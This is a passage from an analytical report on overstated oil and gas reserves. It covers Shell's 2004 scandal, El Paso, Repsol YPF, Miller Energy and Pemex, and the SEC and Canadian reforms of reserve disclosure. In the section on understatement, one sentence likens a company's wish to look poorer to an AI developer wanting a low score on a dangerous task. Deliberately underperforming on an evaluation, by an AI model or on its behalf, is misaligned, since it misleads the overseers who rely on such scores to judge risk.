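The overstatement was also smaller in value than in volume. Oil companies have to publish a standardised estimate of the future cash that their proved reserves will bring in, and Shell cut this figure by $6.6 billion, or 9 per cent. Shell's *Form 20-F/A (Amendment No. 1)*, the corrected annual report for 2002, attributes the small size of the cut to the kind of barrels removed. Shell had not yet paid to develop 88 per cent of them, and many were in places with low profit margins. The correction changed past earnings by less than 1 per cent.

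Shell removed some of the barrels from its reported reserves for reasons that hardly suggest deceit. About 7 per cent of the correction for 2002 arose because Shell had used its own planning prices instead of the year-end price that the SEC then required. The SEC later replaced that rule with a twelve-month average.

### The ratio that Shell wanted to show

The SEC named three causes of the overstatement. The first was Shell's wish to show a strong reserves replacement ratio, which is the reserves a company adds in a year divided by the oil and gas it produces that year. A company whose ratio stays below 100 per cent is running down its reserves. Walter van de Vijver, who ran exploration and production from 2001, told a colleague in November 2003 that the ratio had influenced Shell's share price more than anything else that year.

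Additions equal the change in reserves plus production, so the ratio follows from the published totals:

ratio = (reserves at the end − reserves at the start + production) ÷ production

For 1999, the corrected filing gives the reserves, and the SEC's ratios imply that Shell produced about 1.33 billion barrels. In billions of barrels:

| 1999 | As first reported | Restated |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves at the start | 20.46 | 16.68 |
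| Reserves at the end | 19.87 | 15.29 |
| Change | −0.59 | −1.39 |
| Production | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Net additions | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Replacement ratio | 56% | −5% |

The restated ratio is negative because sales and downward revisions removed slightly more than Shell added. Even the poor figure of 56 per cent came after the managers of exploration and production had rejected a lower one, 37 per cent, from an internal presentation in January 2000.

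Over a longer period the distortion looks different:

| Year | Ratio as reported | Ratio restated | Overstatement at the end of the year (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | | | 3.13 |
| 1998 | 182% | 134% | 3.78 |
| 1999 | 56% | −5% | 4.58 |
| 2000 | 69% | 50% | 4.84 |
| 2001 | 74% | 97% | 4.53 |
| 2002 | 117% | 121% | 4.47 |

An overstatement raises the ratio only while it is growing, and has no effect if it stays the same from year to year. Shell's grew until 2000. It shrank in 2001 and 2002, so the true ratios for those years were higher than the ones Shell had published. This was partly because Shell had booked about 930 million barrels too early, and the correction moved them to the years when they first qualified.

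From 1998 to 2002, Shell's reported reserves barely changed, going from 19.36 to 19.35 billion barrels, so the company reported a reserve replacement ratio of 100 per cent. Its restated reserves fell by 1.36 billion barrels, about a fifth of what it produced over those five years, which gives a ratio of 80 per cent.

The same arithmetic discouraged corrections. If a company removes an old booking without restating earlier years, the removed barrels are subtracted from the current year's additions. Removing a booking of 550 million barrels in 2000 would have lowered that year's reported ratio from 69 to about 28 per cent. Managers therefore had a reason to wait until new bookings could offset the loss, and the SEC found that they did wait.

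### Guidelines looser than the law

Shell's engineers followed internal guidelines when they estimated reserves, and the SEC named these as the second cause. The legal definition of proved reserves dated from 1978, and SEC staff had published more detailed guidance in 2000 and 2001. The guidelines fell short in several ways:

| Question | What the SEC expected | What Shell's guidelines allowed |
|---|---|---|
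| Will anyone buy the gas? | Reasonable certainty that a market exists | Until 2003, an expectation of one |
| Will the company develop the field? | A commitment, such as contracts or firm plans | Until 2003, booking without a commitment |
| Will the government renew the licence? | A long and clear record of renewals | Booking with weaker assurance |
| What if the barrels no longer qualify? | Removal | "Caution" about removal, to avoid fluctuations |

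One change to the guidelines had a particularly large effect. In 1997, after Shell's replacement ratio had lagged behind its competitors' for several years, the company set up a team to find out whether it was too cautious. American competitors used a single best estimate for each field, while Shell used a range of outcomes and their probabilities. The team considered switching every field to the American method but warned that total proved reserves might not increase much, because losses in undeveloped fields could cancel gains in developed ones. Shell decided against a full switch, partly for this reason.

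From 1998, Shell changed its estimation method only for mature fields, where it told its local companies to raise proved reserves to the most likely estimate. In effect, it adopted the new method where doing so raised the figures and kept the old one where a switch might have lowered them. The change accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the proved reserves Shell added in 1998, and for more than 1.2 billion barrels by 2001. Shell disclosed it to investors in one sentence of the annual report: "Estimation methods have been refined during 1998."

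The new method was defensible. Engineers know an old field better than a new one, so their cautious and most likely estimates should be closer together for the old field. But some local companies, particularly in Nigeria, raised their figures without the analysis to support them. The team had also told managers in 1998 that Shell booked undeveloped reserves earlier than its competitors did, and most of the barrels Shell later removed were undeveloped.

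Sir Philip Watts, who ran exploration and production until 2001 and then became Shell's chairman, disputed much of this criticism. In Mondaq's *Letter from Sir Philiip Watts to the FSA* (2004), his lawyers point out that the 2001 guidance was not binding, that experts can reasonably disagree about reserves, and that auditors had supported the 1998 changes. These points have some force for borderline cases, but they don't explain why Shell kept bookings that failed even its own guidelines. Van de Vijver also rejected the idea that the old bookings had been acceptable until the SEC clarified its rules, calling it a cover-up story in an email to a colleague.

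### How the barrels stayed on the books

Gorgon is a giant gas field off the north-west coast of Australia. Shell booked more than 550 million barrels there in 1997, when it had a possible buyer but no sales contract, no firm development plan and no final decision to invest. The Asian financial crisis then delayed demand for the gas, and Shell learned that none of its partners in the field had booked proved reserves. In 1999 new technical work showed that Gorgon held more gas than expected. Shell declined to book the extra gas because it had no market, but kept the original booking even though that gas had no market either.

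In 2000, regional managers asked for ways to remove Gorgon from the reserves gradually, perhaps by offsetting it with new bookings at another gas field, but those bookings were never made. By December 2002 staff regarded Gorgon as "dodgy" and saw that it did not meet Shell's own guidelines, yet it stayed on the books for another year. The company's reserves coordinator said it had "stuck out like a sore thumb" but was "too big to swallow". Davis Polk found no written record of who had made the booking or why, and Watts did not remember it.

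Comparing the partners' bookings would have been a simple test, but outsiders could not easily do it with Shell's published tables, which grouped Australia with Africa, the Middle East and the rest of Asia.

In Nigeria, Shell could count only the oil it would produce before its licences expired. By the end of 1999, producing all the oil it had booked by then required steep increases in output. The forecasts assumed a healthier Nigerian economy, a larger quota for Shell within Nigeria and a larger OPEC quota for the country, although the rule allowed them to assume only existing conditions. In January 2000 a presentation warned managers that perhaps more than 600 million barrels depended on unrealistic forecasts, which seemed to have been "reverse engineered" to support the reserves. The managers stopped booking new reserves but kept those already booked.

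Shell later obtained legal advice that it had the equivalent of a right to renew the licences, which weakens one of the objections. But in autumn 2003 an internal review found that about 750 million of the Nigerian barrels had no supporting project in the business plans, and that another 800 million came from projects at too early a stage. Nigeria accounted for 36 per cent of the final correction for 2002, more than any other country.

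Oman is the hardest case to excuse. Shell owned 34 per cent of the country's main oil company and used the 1998 guidelines to add 251 million barrels there at the end of 2000. The booking made sense only if production stayed level until the licence ended in 2012, but within months production was falling steeply. The Omani government, which had paid Shell fees that depended on expected reserves, began to question the figures. Shell agreed to a first repayment of $30 million but kept reporting its share of the oil to investors as proved. It eventually removed 393 million barrels, of which 249 million were not tied to any identified project.

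### One part-time auditor

Weak internal controls were the third cause. One retired Shell engineer, working part-time and without staff, audited the company's reserves worldwide. He typically audited each local company at most once every four years. He received little training in the SEC's rules and had no power to enforce them, and he reported to the exploration and production managers whose figures he was supposed to check. Between January 1999 and September 2003, he rated no local company "unsatisfactory".

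He did raise some of the right problems. He warned about Nigeria in three annual reports in a row, and in January 2002 he wrote that Shell was sometimes too lenient when it first booked a new field. But he advised against removing the doubtful Omani reserves, and he encouraged some local managers to submit development plans purely to support bookings, even though they would probably never carry out those plans. He later reflected that he should have been more forceful, though he would probably have lost his job for it.

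Shell's outside accountants, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, audited the company's accounts but not its reserves, which appeared there as unaudited supplementary information. According to Watts's lawyers, KPMG wrote in December 2002 that the reserves auditor was competent and independent. If so, KPMG approved an arrangement in which he answered to the people he audited. The letter supports Watts's claim that he trusted the system in good faith. It also suggests that a weak check can be worse than none, because executives can cite the check when somebody raises doubts.

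Judith Boynton, the group's finance chief, was responsible for the accuracy of Shell's statements to the market. Davis Polk found that she did almost nothing to investigate the doubtful bookings before late 2003, although the finance chiefs of Shell's separate businesses had only recently begun reporting to her. Reserves also counted in the scorecards that affected managers' pay. Davis Polk recommended removing reserves from the scorecards regardless of how much pay was involved, because staff had come to believe that the reserves component mattered.

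### What the managers told one another

Van de Vijver succeeded Watts as head of exploration and production in mid-2001 and soon complained that Shell had booked reserves too aggressively under his predecessor. On 11 February 2002 he sent a note to Shell's top executives, the committee of managing directors chaired by Watts. He questioned 2.3 billion barrels of reserves, 1 billion because Shell's guidelines no longer matched the SEC's rules and 1.3 billion because licences might expire before the oil was produced. He did not recommend removing any of these barrels from the reserves. Shell announced its first cut 23 months later.

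Watts asked for a fuller presentation. In May, before the presentation, he urged van de Vijver to leave "no stone unturned" in getting the year's replacement ratio above 100 per cent. The paper van de Vijver brought in July did not address the conflict with the SEC's rules. The minutes record a view that Shell probably would not have to remove the barrels in the short term but could not keep them indefinitely.

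In September 2002 van de Vijver wrote to his fellow directors that the market could "only be 'fooled'" under certain conditions, such as high credibility or real improvement, and that Shell was struggling on all of them. That month Shell booked 380 million barrels at Kashagan, a field in Kazakhstan, although it did not expect to make a final investment decision before 2003. The booking added about 26 points to the 2002 ratio.

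His messages became blunter. In November 2002 he wrote that his staff could not be honest in their business plan about past failures, including "reserves manipulation". A year later, after a performance review he thought was unfair, he told Watts that he was "sick and tired about lying about the extent of our reserves issues".

On 2 December 2003, Van de Vijver's staff sent him a memo with legal advice that management had to tell investors without delay if it accepted that the published reserves were materially wrong. He replied that the memo was "absolute dynamite" and "needs to be destroyed", but Shell's lawyers made sure it was kept.

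The outside directors on the audit committee heard much less. At a briefing in October 2003, nobody told them about a damning new audit of the Nigerian reserves. Their papers suggested that Shell could offset much of the problem by counting gas that it burned on site, which staff had put at about 1 billion barrels. Nobody told the directors that a note written no later than the day before the meeting had cut that estimate to 300 million.

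In February 2004, van de Vijver told analysts that reviews of Nigeria and Oman had produced a "shock outcome" the previous year. But in December 2003, he had written to colleagues that he thought they had known much earlier.

Watts's lawyers argued that none of the warnings had called the published reserves false, and that the exploration and production business had told him no removals were necessary. They added that many of the bookings dated from before his time, some from as early as 1986, and that he had pressed for a full review after two bad audits in November 2003. Van de Vijver's lawyer complained that Davis Polk had left out his client's "extraordinary efforts" (Los Angeles Times, *Shell Execs Knew Reserves Were Overstated*). Van de Vijver repeatedly raised the problem and twice considered removing all the doubtful reserves at once. But he treated the problem mainly as a threat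 to business targets, and Shell went on publishing the figures.

The SEC concluded that Shell knew its reserves did not qualify, or was reckless in not knowing. That seems right for the later years, because by 2002 senior managers had the doubts about the reserves in writing. Some of the original bookings may have been honest misjudgements under poor guidelines.

### Penalties and payments

The boards of Shell's two parent companies asked Watts and van de Vijver to resign in March 2004, and Boynton stepped aside the following month. In August the company paid the SEC a $120 million penalty and promised to spend another $5 million on a compliance programme. It also moved the reserves auditor out of the exploration and production business and gave the auditor more staff and direct access to the audit committee.

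Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Shell £17 million, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines Shell £17,000,000 For Market Abuse* (2004). The regulator's previous record fine was £4 million, according to The Independent's *Regulators to pursue former Shell chiefs over market abuse*.

Investors waited years before the SEC began, in April 2010, to distribute about $113.5 million to more than 84,000 of them, according to NYU SEED, a database of enforcement cases. The average was about $1,350 each. The FSA's fines went back to the financial industry rather than to the shareholders who had lost money. Shell also agreed to pay $90 million to American employees who held its shares, and its insurers covered $25 million of that, according to The Independent's *Shell to pay £50m damages in US over reserves scandal*.

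American prosecutors declined to charge Shell, citing its cooperation and its settlement with the SEC (Energy News Bulletin, *Shell restructures escapes US prosecution*). The FSA ended its enquiries into individuals in November 2005 without taking action or giving reasons (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority Closes Enquiries Into Shell Individuals*, 2005). The SEC did the same for Watts, van de Vijver and Boynton in August 2006 (Oil Change International, *US regulator clears ex Shell boss*, 2006).

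Shell settled without admitting or denying the regulators' findings. Elsewhere it conceded most of the facts, but not the legal conclusion that it had committed fraud. Its boards accepted Davis Polk's report in full, and their chairmen spoke of "disturbing deficiencies". Shell also acknowledged in its corrected annual report that executives and employees had encouraged bookings of reserves and discouraged removals.

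### Were the penalties too small?

*Fined millions, makes billions* (2004), an article in the trade magazine Process Engineering, estimated Shell's two fines at over $150 million together. Shell earned about that much every three days in 2004, when its net income was a record $18.5 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Royal Dutch/Shell cuts reserves again*.

On the day of the first announcement, shares in Shell Transport, the British parent company, fell by 7.5 per cent, which cut its market value by about £2.9 billion. The two fines came to roughly £84 million at the exchange rate of the time, or 3 per cent of that loss. A company that cares about its share price would fear the market's reaction much more than the regulators. But part of the fall only corrected a price that the false figures had inflated, and shareholders bore all of it. Shareholders, including many whom Shell had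 misled, would also have paid for a larger fine.

Regulators also had a reason to be lenient. Shell announced the problem before any government agency got involved, then gave regulators access to its files. The FSA said Shell's fine would otherwise have been significantly higher. Lower penalties for companies that come forward may be the best way to learn of false figures that outsiders have little chance of finding.

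None of this justifies leaving the managers alone, and the criticism that regulators did so is much stronger. Beard (2006), in *Shell execs won't face charges*, observed that the company was fined heavily but no individual was held accountable. Proving a case against any one manager might have been difficult, since they shared responsibility and could all point to auditors who had not objected. But if regulators never bring such cases, executives in their position risk little more than losing their jobs.

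## Other companies that overstated or understated their reserves

On 17 February 2004, less than six weeks after Shell's first cut, El Paso announced a proportionally larger one. El Paso was a Texan pipeline company that had expanded into gas production by merging with Sonat in 1999 and Coastal in 2001. It removed 1.8 trillion cubic feet from its proved reserves, counting its oil as the equivalent amount of gas. Dittrick (2004) reported in *El Paso slashes its reserves estimates by 41%* that this left 2.64 trillion. The Spanish company Repsol YPF cut its reserves by a quarter in January 2006. Both companies had published figures that were too high, and managers at both had wanted high figures.

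### El Paso: managers who certified their own figures

The SEC (2008) alleged that El Paso had inflated its reserves, in a complaint against the company, two subsidiaries and five former managers. All the defendants settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on whether they were true.

Rodney Erskine ran exploration and production from January 2001, with Randy Bartley as his deputy. The SEC alleged that they pushed the company's districts to maximise reserves. For example, Bartley set aggressive targets for the district that produced gas from coal seams, and its head passed the pressure on to the staff who estimated its reserves.

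The complaint mentions no bonuses tied to reserves, but a high figure also protected El Paso's profits. El Paso used an accounting method that records spending on finding and developing oil and gas as an asset. The asset's value may not exceed a ceiling, roughly the future cash expected from proved reserves, discounted at 10 per cent a year. A company with $5 billion of recorded costs and a $4 billion ceiling has to deduct $1 billion from its earnings. Overstated reserves raise the ceiling and postpone the deduction. El Paso's corrections eventually reduced its shareholders' equity by $1.7 billion, according to the SEC's settlement announcement (2008).

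Before the merger, Coastal had a group of reserves engineers who ran no fields and whose job was to enforce the SEC's rules. Erskine then made the head of each district responsible for certifying that district's reserves, and El Paso's financial auditor relied on these certificates. In 2001 the head of the coal-gas district certified that all his staff had received, read and been trained in the company's reserves policy, but this was untrue.

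Outsiders had warned El Paso about some of the bookings. In the last days of 1999, Coastal booked 412 billion cubic feet of gas in the Castlegate formation in Utah, about 11 per cent of its reserves. It assigned the gas to 150 undrilled sites on the evidence of two producing wells and three test locations. El Paso was examining Coastal's books before the merger, and its consulting engineers wrote in January 2000 that all of this gas should be classed as probable rather than proved. After poor drilling results, staff removed the original bookings that year but booked about 126 other sites in deeper reservoirs, some of them untested. El Paso reported part of the Castlegate gas as proved until it sold the reserves in 2002.

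In November 2002, two El Paso engineers told the Houston Business Journal that head office had ordered 300 billion cubic feet of reserves put back on the books. A lawyer from Erskine's own division investigated for a week and wrote a two-page memo that mostly repeated what Bartley had told him.

The targets also affected where El Paso drilled. In 2002, SEC staff objected to coal-gas bookings at sites not next to a producing well, and El Paso agreed to remove 153 billion cubic feet. To limit the loss, Bartley had new wells drilled where they would support the most bookings instead of where they would produce the most gas. According to the SEC, this significantly delayed El Paso's expected gas production.

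Doug Foshee became chief executive in September 2003, and El Paso then replaced its outside reserves engineers, as Dittrick reported. A company spokesman said the review of reserves for the end of 2003 had uncovered the overstatement, according to Accounting Today's *El Paso settles energy fraud charges with SEC*.

Erskine paid a penalty of $75,000 and the other four managers paid $40,000 each. El Paso itself paid no fine, whereas at Shell only the company paid. The penalties at El Paso were small, but at least the people who paid them had pushed for the false figures or certified them.

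### Repsol YPF: a legal change that did not explain the cut

Repsol YPF removed 1,254 million barrels of oil equivalent, of which 52 per cent were in Bolivia and 41 per cent in Argentina. In its first announcement, Repsol YPF (2006) attributed the cut mainly to a new Bolivian law on oil and gas and better knowledge of certain fields. Both would be honest reasons to revise an estimate. Oil & Gas Journal's *Repsol YPF cuts oil and gas reserves estimate by 25%* also mentions doubts about whether Argentina would extend the company's concessions.

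Less than five months later, after a review with the law firm King & Spalding, the audit committee gave the board a different explanation. Repsol YPF's annual report for 2005, *Form 20-F*, summarises the findings. The company's process for estimating reserves in both countries had been flawed from 1999 to 2004, so a new law could not be the main explanation. Staff did not properly understand the SEC's rules. They were too optimistic about the fields and about finding buyers for Bolivian gas, and they focused on the reserves replacement ratio, as Shell's managers had. The company had no proper procedure for settling disagreements about reserves, and people tended to treat bad news as another department's responsibility.

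The review found no evidence that anyone had acted for personal gain. This finding deserves some caution because the company was investigating itself, and the review also cleared the current directors and top executives. But it is plausible, since staff who want their company to look successful may believe optimistic forecasts without being paid to, and removing bonuses would not prevent that.

In 2005, Repsol YPF's new management took reserves control away from the business units and made it report to the audit committee. At the next year-end count, the company cut its reserves by a quarter. It expected a charge of less than €50 million, in a year when it earned over €3 billion, so an investor who looked only at profits would hardly have noticed the cut.

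### Miller Energy: the auditor who accepted the starting figure

Miller Energy, a small American company, overstated the value of its oil and gas. It bought fields in Alaska for an estimated $4.5 million and then reported them at $480 million, according to NYU's enforcement database. The inflated value helped its stock, which had traded for pennies, get listed on the New York Stock Exchange, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG fined after allowing oil firm overvalue assets by 100 times*.

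Accounting rules required Miller to record the fields at fair value, roughly the price they would fetch in an ordinary sale. In a filing about an earlier audit of the company, the SEC argued that Miller had taken the value of its oil and gas from a reserve report, which does not measure fair value. An estimate of the oil in a field can be reasonable even if no buyer would pay close to the value calculated from it. The reported value was more than a hundred times the purchase price, and although buyers sometimes find bargains, a gap that large should have prompted any auditor to ask why the seller had accepted so little.

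KPMG became Miller's auditor in 2011, the year after the purchase, and approved the accounts without reservations. The SEC (2017) found that the firm had not properly assessed the risks of taking Miller on as a client or staffed the audit adequately. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, professional standards also required KPMG to consider how the values at the start of the year affected the new accounts. KPMG failed to gather enough evidence about those starting values.

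KPMG returned about $4.7 million in fees and paid a $1 million penalty and about $560,000 in interest, according to Fox Business' *KPMG Pays SEC $6.2 Million For Miller Energy Audit Failures*. The partner in charge paid $25,000 and temporarily lost the right to practise before the SEC. Neither KPMG nor the partner admitted or denied the findings. Because most of the money was returned fees, the case did not cost KPMG much more than it had earned from Miller, apart from any harm to its reputation.

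### Pemex: the same fields under a different definition

Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, files reports with the SEC because it borrows from American investors. In September 2002, it revised its proved reserves for 2000 to comply with the SEC's definition, removing 6.755 billion barrels of oil and other liquids (25 per cent) and gas equivalent to 2.334 billion barrels (41 per cent), according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Fitch* (2002). Pemex's *Form 20-F/A* (2002), the amended annual report, gives the new total as 23.5 billion barrels of oil equivalent. The old total must have been about 32.6 billion, so the revision cut it by 28 per cent, a larger share than Shell removed.

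The fields had not changed. Pemex had previously followed industry definitions, which required reasonable certainty that the oil was commercially recoverable. Fitch, a credit rating agency, believed the SEC also required certainty that the company would develop the oil in the short term.

Most of the reserves that failed this test were in the Chicontepec region. Even after the cut, Pemex reported 619 million barrels of proved undeveloped reserves there, spread across 1,408 sites, or about 0.44 million barrels per site. Akal, its giant offshore field, held 3.2 billion undeveloped barrels at 65 sites, or about 50 million per site. Pemex would have needed over a hundred times as many wells at Chicontepec to produce the same amount of oil, which is a good reason to doubt that it would drill them soon.

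Pemex had a motive to report a high figure, since large reserves reassure lenders. But it had used a recognised definition and had already left Chicontepec's undeveloped reserves out of the cash flow estimates it gave investors. Fitch did not expect the revision to affect Pemex's credit materially. The case looks more like a loose definition than misreporting.

A change of definition also makes it hard to see how the amount of oil is changing. Petroleum News' *Mexico boosts output targets, but slashes reserves* attributes a drop from 30.8 to 20.08 billion barrels to tougher accounting standards. But according to Pemex's *F-4* (2003), a registration document for new notes and bonds, the company had already reported 21.9 billion for the end of 2001 under the SEC's definition. If the 30.8 billion was the old-definition figure for the same date, the new definition explains about 8.9 billion of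 the drop. The other 1.8 billion would reflect a further year of production and revisions.

Because Pemex needed to borrow, the SEC had an influence over it that it never had over Kuwait. Pemex had sold $2.25 billion of notes and bonds that it promised to try to exchange for SEC-registered ones by 2 October 2002. It missed the date and had to pay extra interest, which reached 0.5 per cent a year, or about $11 million. *F-4* does not attribute the delay to the reserves, and Pemex was correcting other errors in its accounts at the time. But the episode shows that a state company that wants foreign money may have to accept foreign rules. Outside engineers still apply the SEC's definition in Mexico. The consultancy GLJ (2026) used it to audit 46 fields in February 2026, though these held only 2.4 per cent of Pemex's proved reserves.

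### A lower figure for the tax office

According to the SEC's complaint, El Paso also persuaded county tax authorities in 2002 and 2003 that its producing reserves at Santa Fe Ranch, a field in South Texas, were materially lower than the figure it used for its SEC reports. This significantly reduced its tax bill. Erskine, Bartley and the district's head knew of the difference and did not look into it.

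Tax and securities reporting have somewhat different standards, so the two figures did not have to match. Still, El Paso gave investors a high figure and tax officials a low one for the same field in the same years. This is better evidence that incentives affect the figures companies report than a comparison between companies with different fields and managers. It does not prove that El Paso understated its reserves to anyone, because the figures for investors were inflated and the lower one may have been correct.

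Regulators have good reason to pursue overstatement, because investors who paid too much for their shares complain. Shareholders are usually pleased when a company later reports more oil than it first did. Lists of enforcement cases would therefore include more overstatements than understatements even if companies did both equally often. A company facing a large damages claim may want to understate its reserves to look poorer, much as an AI developer may want a low score on a dangerous task.

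### Telling misreporting from honest revision

When El Paso settled, the SEC's head of enforcement, Linda Thomsen, said that although proved reserves are estimates, "that does not mean anything goes", as CFO reported. El Paso's Rocky Mountain district made both honest and dishonest changes to its reserves within a few months. Gas prices were so low at the end of September 2001 that nearly all its undrilled reserves became unprofitable and no longer counted as proved. Prices had partly recovered by December, so the district could properly restore some of them. But its engineers restored others by assuming costs below what El Paso was paying. An outsider could easily have attributed all of these changes to the gas price.

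El Paso regularly compared its estimates for wells in South Texas before and after drilling, so its own records showed that the earlier estimates were too high. By the end of 2002, it expected to recover only 67 per cent of what it had estimated for the wells drilled that year. One of its engineers later put the figure at 50 per cent, and by the second quarter of 2003 was finding only 39 per cent. An honest estimator whose estimates keep proving too high lowers the next ones, but El Paso did not lower its figures for undrilled sites. The district's head certified that future revisions were much more likely to be upward than downward.

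One assumption did much of the damage. El Paso assumed that output from many South Texas wells would eventually settle into a decline of 7 per cent a year, based on an old study of a single field where the wells were further apart. It later concluded that 12 to 13 per cent was right. If a well produces 100 units in one year and its output then falls by a fixed share each year, the total is 100 divided by that share:

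100 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,430 units

100 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 830 units

The second total is 42 per cent lower. The effect on a real well is smaller because the minimum rate applies only late in the well's life, but the change still reduced the district's proved reserves by at least 25 per cent.

The sale of some Colorado properties provides even stronger evidence of what managers knew. In the documents for buyers, El Paso's staff moved 67 billion cubic feet of gas from proved to probable reserves. The head of the district knew this, but El Paso still counted the gas as proved in its annual report for 2001. Unlike the buyers, shareholders could not examine the data behind the figures.

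Even where a company misreported its reserves, the size of its correction may not show by how much. El Paso removed 3.3 trillion cubic feet from its reserves for the end of 2000. It started from its new estimate for the end of 2003 and adjusted for the gas it had produced in between, rather than reconstructing what its engineers could have known in 2000. The correction may therefore include gas that someone could honestly have called proved at the time. Repsol YPF restated its past figures according to when the barrels had failed to meet the SEC's rules, which gives a better idea of how much its staff should have left out.

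## How the rules on reserve reporting were reformed

In 2003, Canada began requiring oil companies to have an outsider check their reserve figures. In the United States, the SEC left outside checks voluntary in a rule it adopted at the end of 2008, and instead required companies to disclose more about how they reach their estimates. Governments that want reliable figures from AI developers also have to decide whether to require outside checks.

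| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First year-end under the new rules | 2003 | 2009 |
| Outside check of reserves | Compulsory for most companies | Voluntary |
| Classes that companies must publish | Proved and probable | Proved |
| Oil price behind the estimates | Forecast | Average of the past twelve months |
| Who answers for the figures | Two officers and two directors sign a report | The company describes its controls and its chief estimator's qualifications |

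### Definitions from the engineers

Both regulators relied on definitions that petroleum engineers had written. Canada's come from a handbook that a group of engineers in Calgary maintains. The SEC took many of its definitions from the Petroleum Resources Management System, which the Society of Petroleum Engineers sponsors with six other organisations.

This system sorts oil by the state of the project and by how sure the engineers are of the quantity. The project's state separates reserves from contingent resources, which fail the commercial test, and from prospective resources, which nobody has discovered yet. Certainty about the quantity runs from proved to possible. The two are easy to confuse. Better geological data could not turn Gorgon's extra gas into reserves, because Shell had no market for it.

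The system has no legal force of its own, and regulators can adopt as much of it as they like. The SEC left out the word "commercial" because companies demand different returns before they invest, so with that word included, two partners in the same field could report different reserves. It instead tests whether the oil would bring in more than it costs to produce.

The Society also has standards for people who estimate and audit reserves, which it issued in 1977 and revised in 2007, according to Harrell's *SPE Estimating and Auditing Standards*. They define terms, set minimum qualifications and require independence, objectivity and confidentiality. So the profession had long had a standard for independent reserves auditors when Shell relied on one who was not independent, but Shell was not obliged to follow it.

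### Canada's compulsory check

The Ontario Securities Commission's *National Instrument 51-101 Standards of Disclosure for Oil and Gas Activities* (2023) requires an oil company that reports to Canadian securities regulators to file a report every year from one or more independent evaluators or auditors. The evaluators or auditors must evaluate or audit at least 75 per cent of the value of the company's proved and probable reserves and review the rest. Value means expected future net revenue, discounted at 10 per cent a year. Regulators can grant exemptions.

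Measuring coverage by value directs the outsiders' attention to the barrels that matter most to investors. But most of the barrels Shell had to remove were far from production, so they made up a much smaller share of its reserves by value than by volume. In principle, barrels like those could all fall within the quarter that gets only a review.

The company chooses and pays the evaluator who checks its figures, and the Canadian rules try to limit this conflict of interest by involving the board of directors. The evaluator reports to the board. Before approving the figures, the board must meet both the evaluator and the managers and find out whether anything restricted the evaluator's work. If the company wants to change evaluators, the board must find out why and whether there was a dispute with management. Evaluators must also belong to a professional body that can suspend or expel them,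 so they risk more than the loss of one client.

Another objection is that the company supplies the data. The company must give evaluators everything they reasonably need, and evaluators who have reservations must state the cause and, if known, the effect on the figures. If the company could remove the cause, the report does not satisfy the filing requirement. A company therefore can't meet the requirement by withholding files and publishing the evaluator's reservations. But evaluators can't ask for a study they don't know exists, and this weakness would remain even if the government paid their fee.

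### What the SEC changed

The SEC's old rules dated from 1978 and 1982. The Shell scandal had raised doubts about reported reserves, but many oil companies complained that the rules were outdated and too strict, and kept them from counting oil they were confident of producing. The SEC's new rule, *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting* (2009), responded to both concerns by loosening several tests for proved reserves and adding disclosures.

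The new rule replaced the year-end price that companies had used with a twelve-month average of the prices on the first day of each month. SEC economists found that year-end prices were 16 to 41 per cent more volatile than annual averages, depending on the region and the type of oil or gas.

Suppose a field's oil costs $60 a barrel to produce. Oil sells for $80 on the first of every month from January to October, then for $50 throughout November and December. Under the old rule, the field has no reserves at the end of the year because the year-end price is $50. Under the new rule, the field still counts because the average price is $75. If oil stays at $50 throughout the next year, the company removes the field from its reserves a year later than it would have under the old rule.

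This reform leaves companies little room for judgement, because anyone can look up the twelve prices. The SEC rejected forecasts and futures prices partly because they would have needed more assumptions. Companies may add a table showing their reserves at other prices if they explain their assumptions.

**Reliable technology.** To prove reserves, a company used to need production or a flow test, in which oil runs from a well. This evidence was hard to fake, but the requirement excluded other good evidence, and environmental restrictions made flow tests impractical in places such as the Gulf of Mexico. Companies may now use any technology that has produced consistent and repeatable results in the same rock formation or a similar one.

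The SEC had also proposed that the technology be "widely accepted" and lead to correct conclusions at least 90 per cent of the time. Companies objected that the first condition would exclude methods they had developed themselves, and that the second would be hard to verify continually. The SEC dropped both. Each company now judges which of its methods are reliable. SEC staff can ask for the evidence, but investors can't. The company has to publish only a short summary of its methods, which needn't name the fields, and only when it first reports reserves or adds a material amount.

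Dropping the 90 per cent test was a loss, because an auditor can check a company's record of how often its methods succeed. However, a method need not be right nine times out of ten to support a proved figure, since a cautious engineer can allow for its imprecision by choosing a lower estimate.

**Undeveloped reserves** are those a company can't produce without drilling new wells or spending heavily on existing ones. Under the old rules, companies needed "reasonable certainty" to book reserves at undrilled sites next to a producing well, and "certainty" for sites further away. The new rule requires reasonable certainty everywhere. Under this rule, El Paso could have argued for keeping the coal-gas bookings it had to remove in 2002.

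In return, the SEC set a limit of five years for developing such reserves. This addresses bookings that stay in the accounts while nobody builds anything. The draft allowed exceptions only in "unusual" circumstances. Companies replied that large and remote projects routinely take longer, and the final rule refers to "specific" circumstances. A company must explain why large amounts in a field or country have remained undeveloped for five years or more. Shell booked Gorgon in 1997, so under such a rule it might have had to defend the booking by the end of 2002. It would probably have said, correctly, that remote gas projects take a long time.

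The SEC also dropped a proposed table that would have shown how much undeveloped oil a company had developed in each of five years, and at what cost. Companies said the table would be misleading because they often spend the money years before the oil is reclassified as developed. They now describe their progress in prose, which is harder to compare.

Before the reform, companies could not include probable and possible reserves in their SEC filings, so many published them on their websites using their own definitions. Companies may now include these reserves in filings if they use the SEC's definitions and explain the greater uncertainty. This could reduce the temptation to call doubtful barrels proved, since companies can now report them as probable or possible. It particularly helps small explorers that have few proved reserves. But disclosure is optional, so companies with disappointing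 figures can leave them out. The SEC expected investors to put pressure on companies that did not disclose.

**Reserves by country.** Companies must now name any country that holds at least 15 per cent of their proved reserves, unless its government forbids it. This rule would not have exposed Gorgon, which made up less than 3 per cent of Shell's total. The SEC had proposed separate figures for fields or geological basins with at least 10 per cent of reserves, but companies said that rivals and buyers would exploit the figures. *Disclosure Regulation and Competitive Interactions*, by Badia, Duro and colleagues, lends this complaint some support. They studied North American oil companies and found that disclosures about reserves inform competitors, which harms the company that makes them.

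### Why the SEC did not require audits

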